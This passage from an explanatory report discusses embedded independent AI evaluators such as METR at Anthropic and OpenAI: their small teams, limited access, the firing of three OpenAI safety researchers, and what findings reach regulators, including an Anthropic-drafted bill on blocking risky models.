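METR's *Featured Research* says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to their models and free tokens to use them. METR therefore doesn't rely on the companies to pay its staff, but it couldn't do this work without their cooperation.

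### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave whole areas unreviewed. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

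He is right about a full audit. But three weeks later METR published an estimate that, Mowshowitz reports, led many readers to change their view of how fast AI is advancing. That investigation took a few months and focused on one question. Six people can probably do a few like it a year, so it matters a great deal who picks the questions.

METR said its reports would describe the limits of its work, which addresses Krell's worry that readers might mistake a partial review for a complete one. Anthropic is also adding other evaluators, though with less access. Another security specialist, John Strand, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hoped that other developers would copy it.

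OpenAI's critics complain more about the scope of the assessors' access, which Von Arx calls very narrow. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". Both can be right, because access can be deep within one training run and still exclude the rest of the company. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

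Both companies also choose their own evaluators. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year has a reason to be tactful, as METR admitted in its Hugging Face report. The right to criticise redactions in public reduces the problem, but a company that dislikes the criticism can decline to renew the arrangement.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In its first statement, the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside established procedures. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that the alleged mishandling included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

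Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but had not specified what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. In September, a news site published a story about the technique behind Astra, and OpenAI began to investigate the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt as a contractor for the Hugging Face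 investigation, and some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site, and all three researchers deny giving any to outsiders.

Wang's case was different. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and she says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

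OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking clear policies and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". It said using Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the firings. The researchers, who had been pressing companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, think their safety work was the real reason. Outsiders can't determine why they were fired, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence and the researchers have an interest in clearing their names.

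Whichever account is right, employees may now be afraid to talk to evaluators, and Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are. OpenAI has secrets to protect, but its staff need to know in advance what they can share. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked the company to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups and to keep its promise on embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that an OpenAI research leader told staff the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

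The November agreements did not satisfy Korbak. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Anthropic's rule lets staff share anything outside three categories, which is easier for a nervous employee to follow than OpenAI's list of approved people.

### What reaches a public authority

Regulators can read the published reports like anyone else. Press accounts of the two programmes mention no duty to send findings to a public authority and no authority that receives the unredacted reports. If METR found something alarming at Anthropic, it could publish a warning with the key evidence missing, and officials would have to ask the company for that evidence.

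The European AI Office could use its power to demand documents, and could use METR's table of what it couldn't discuss to decide where to start. CAISI, in the United States, could only request documents.

In June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds, and the Commerce Department later lifted the order, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. But no American law connects an evaluator's finding to such a decision.

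In a letter to California's governor on 15 October, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to ask a court to block a model when a review finds a serious risk. It had already circulated a draft federal bill along these lines. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explained that the Commerce Department would use an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case in court (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

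PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* reports that the draft would let the government act only on a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The harm must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that escapes its developer's control. METR's November finding, the most important result from an embedded team so far, would probably not give the government grounds to act, because faster research is not itself an imminent harm of any of these kinds.

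Mowshowitz objected that the draft would override too much state law in return for a weak federal standard. Cimino replied that the text was a basis for discussion, that it left out some of what Anthropic wants, and that the company would revise the part on state law. Senators have debated a separate bill that would let the government block unsafe models, but Congress left for its pre-election break without advancing it.

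Even without the power to block models, an authority with a legal right of access could see the evidence that Anthropic redacted and keep it confidential, as bank supervisors do with loan data. It could choose the questions and send evaluators to developers that never volunteered. A company couldn't end the arrangement after a bad report. The law could also protect employees who talk to evaluators, so that they wouldn't have to guess which conversations might get them fired.

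The authority would still need enough experts to make good use of this right. A first step that needs fewer experts would be to require developers to give a designated authority every embedded evaluator's full report, along with the list of questions the company ruled out. METR has already done the evaluation at Anthropic, so a few specialists with security clearance could read the missing pages.
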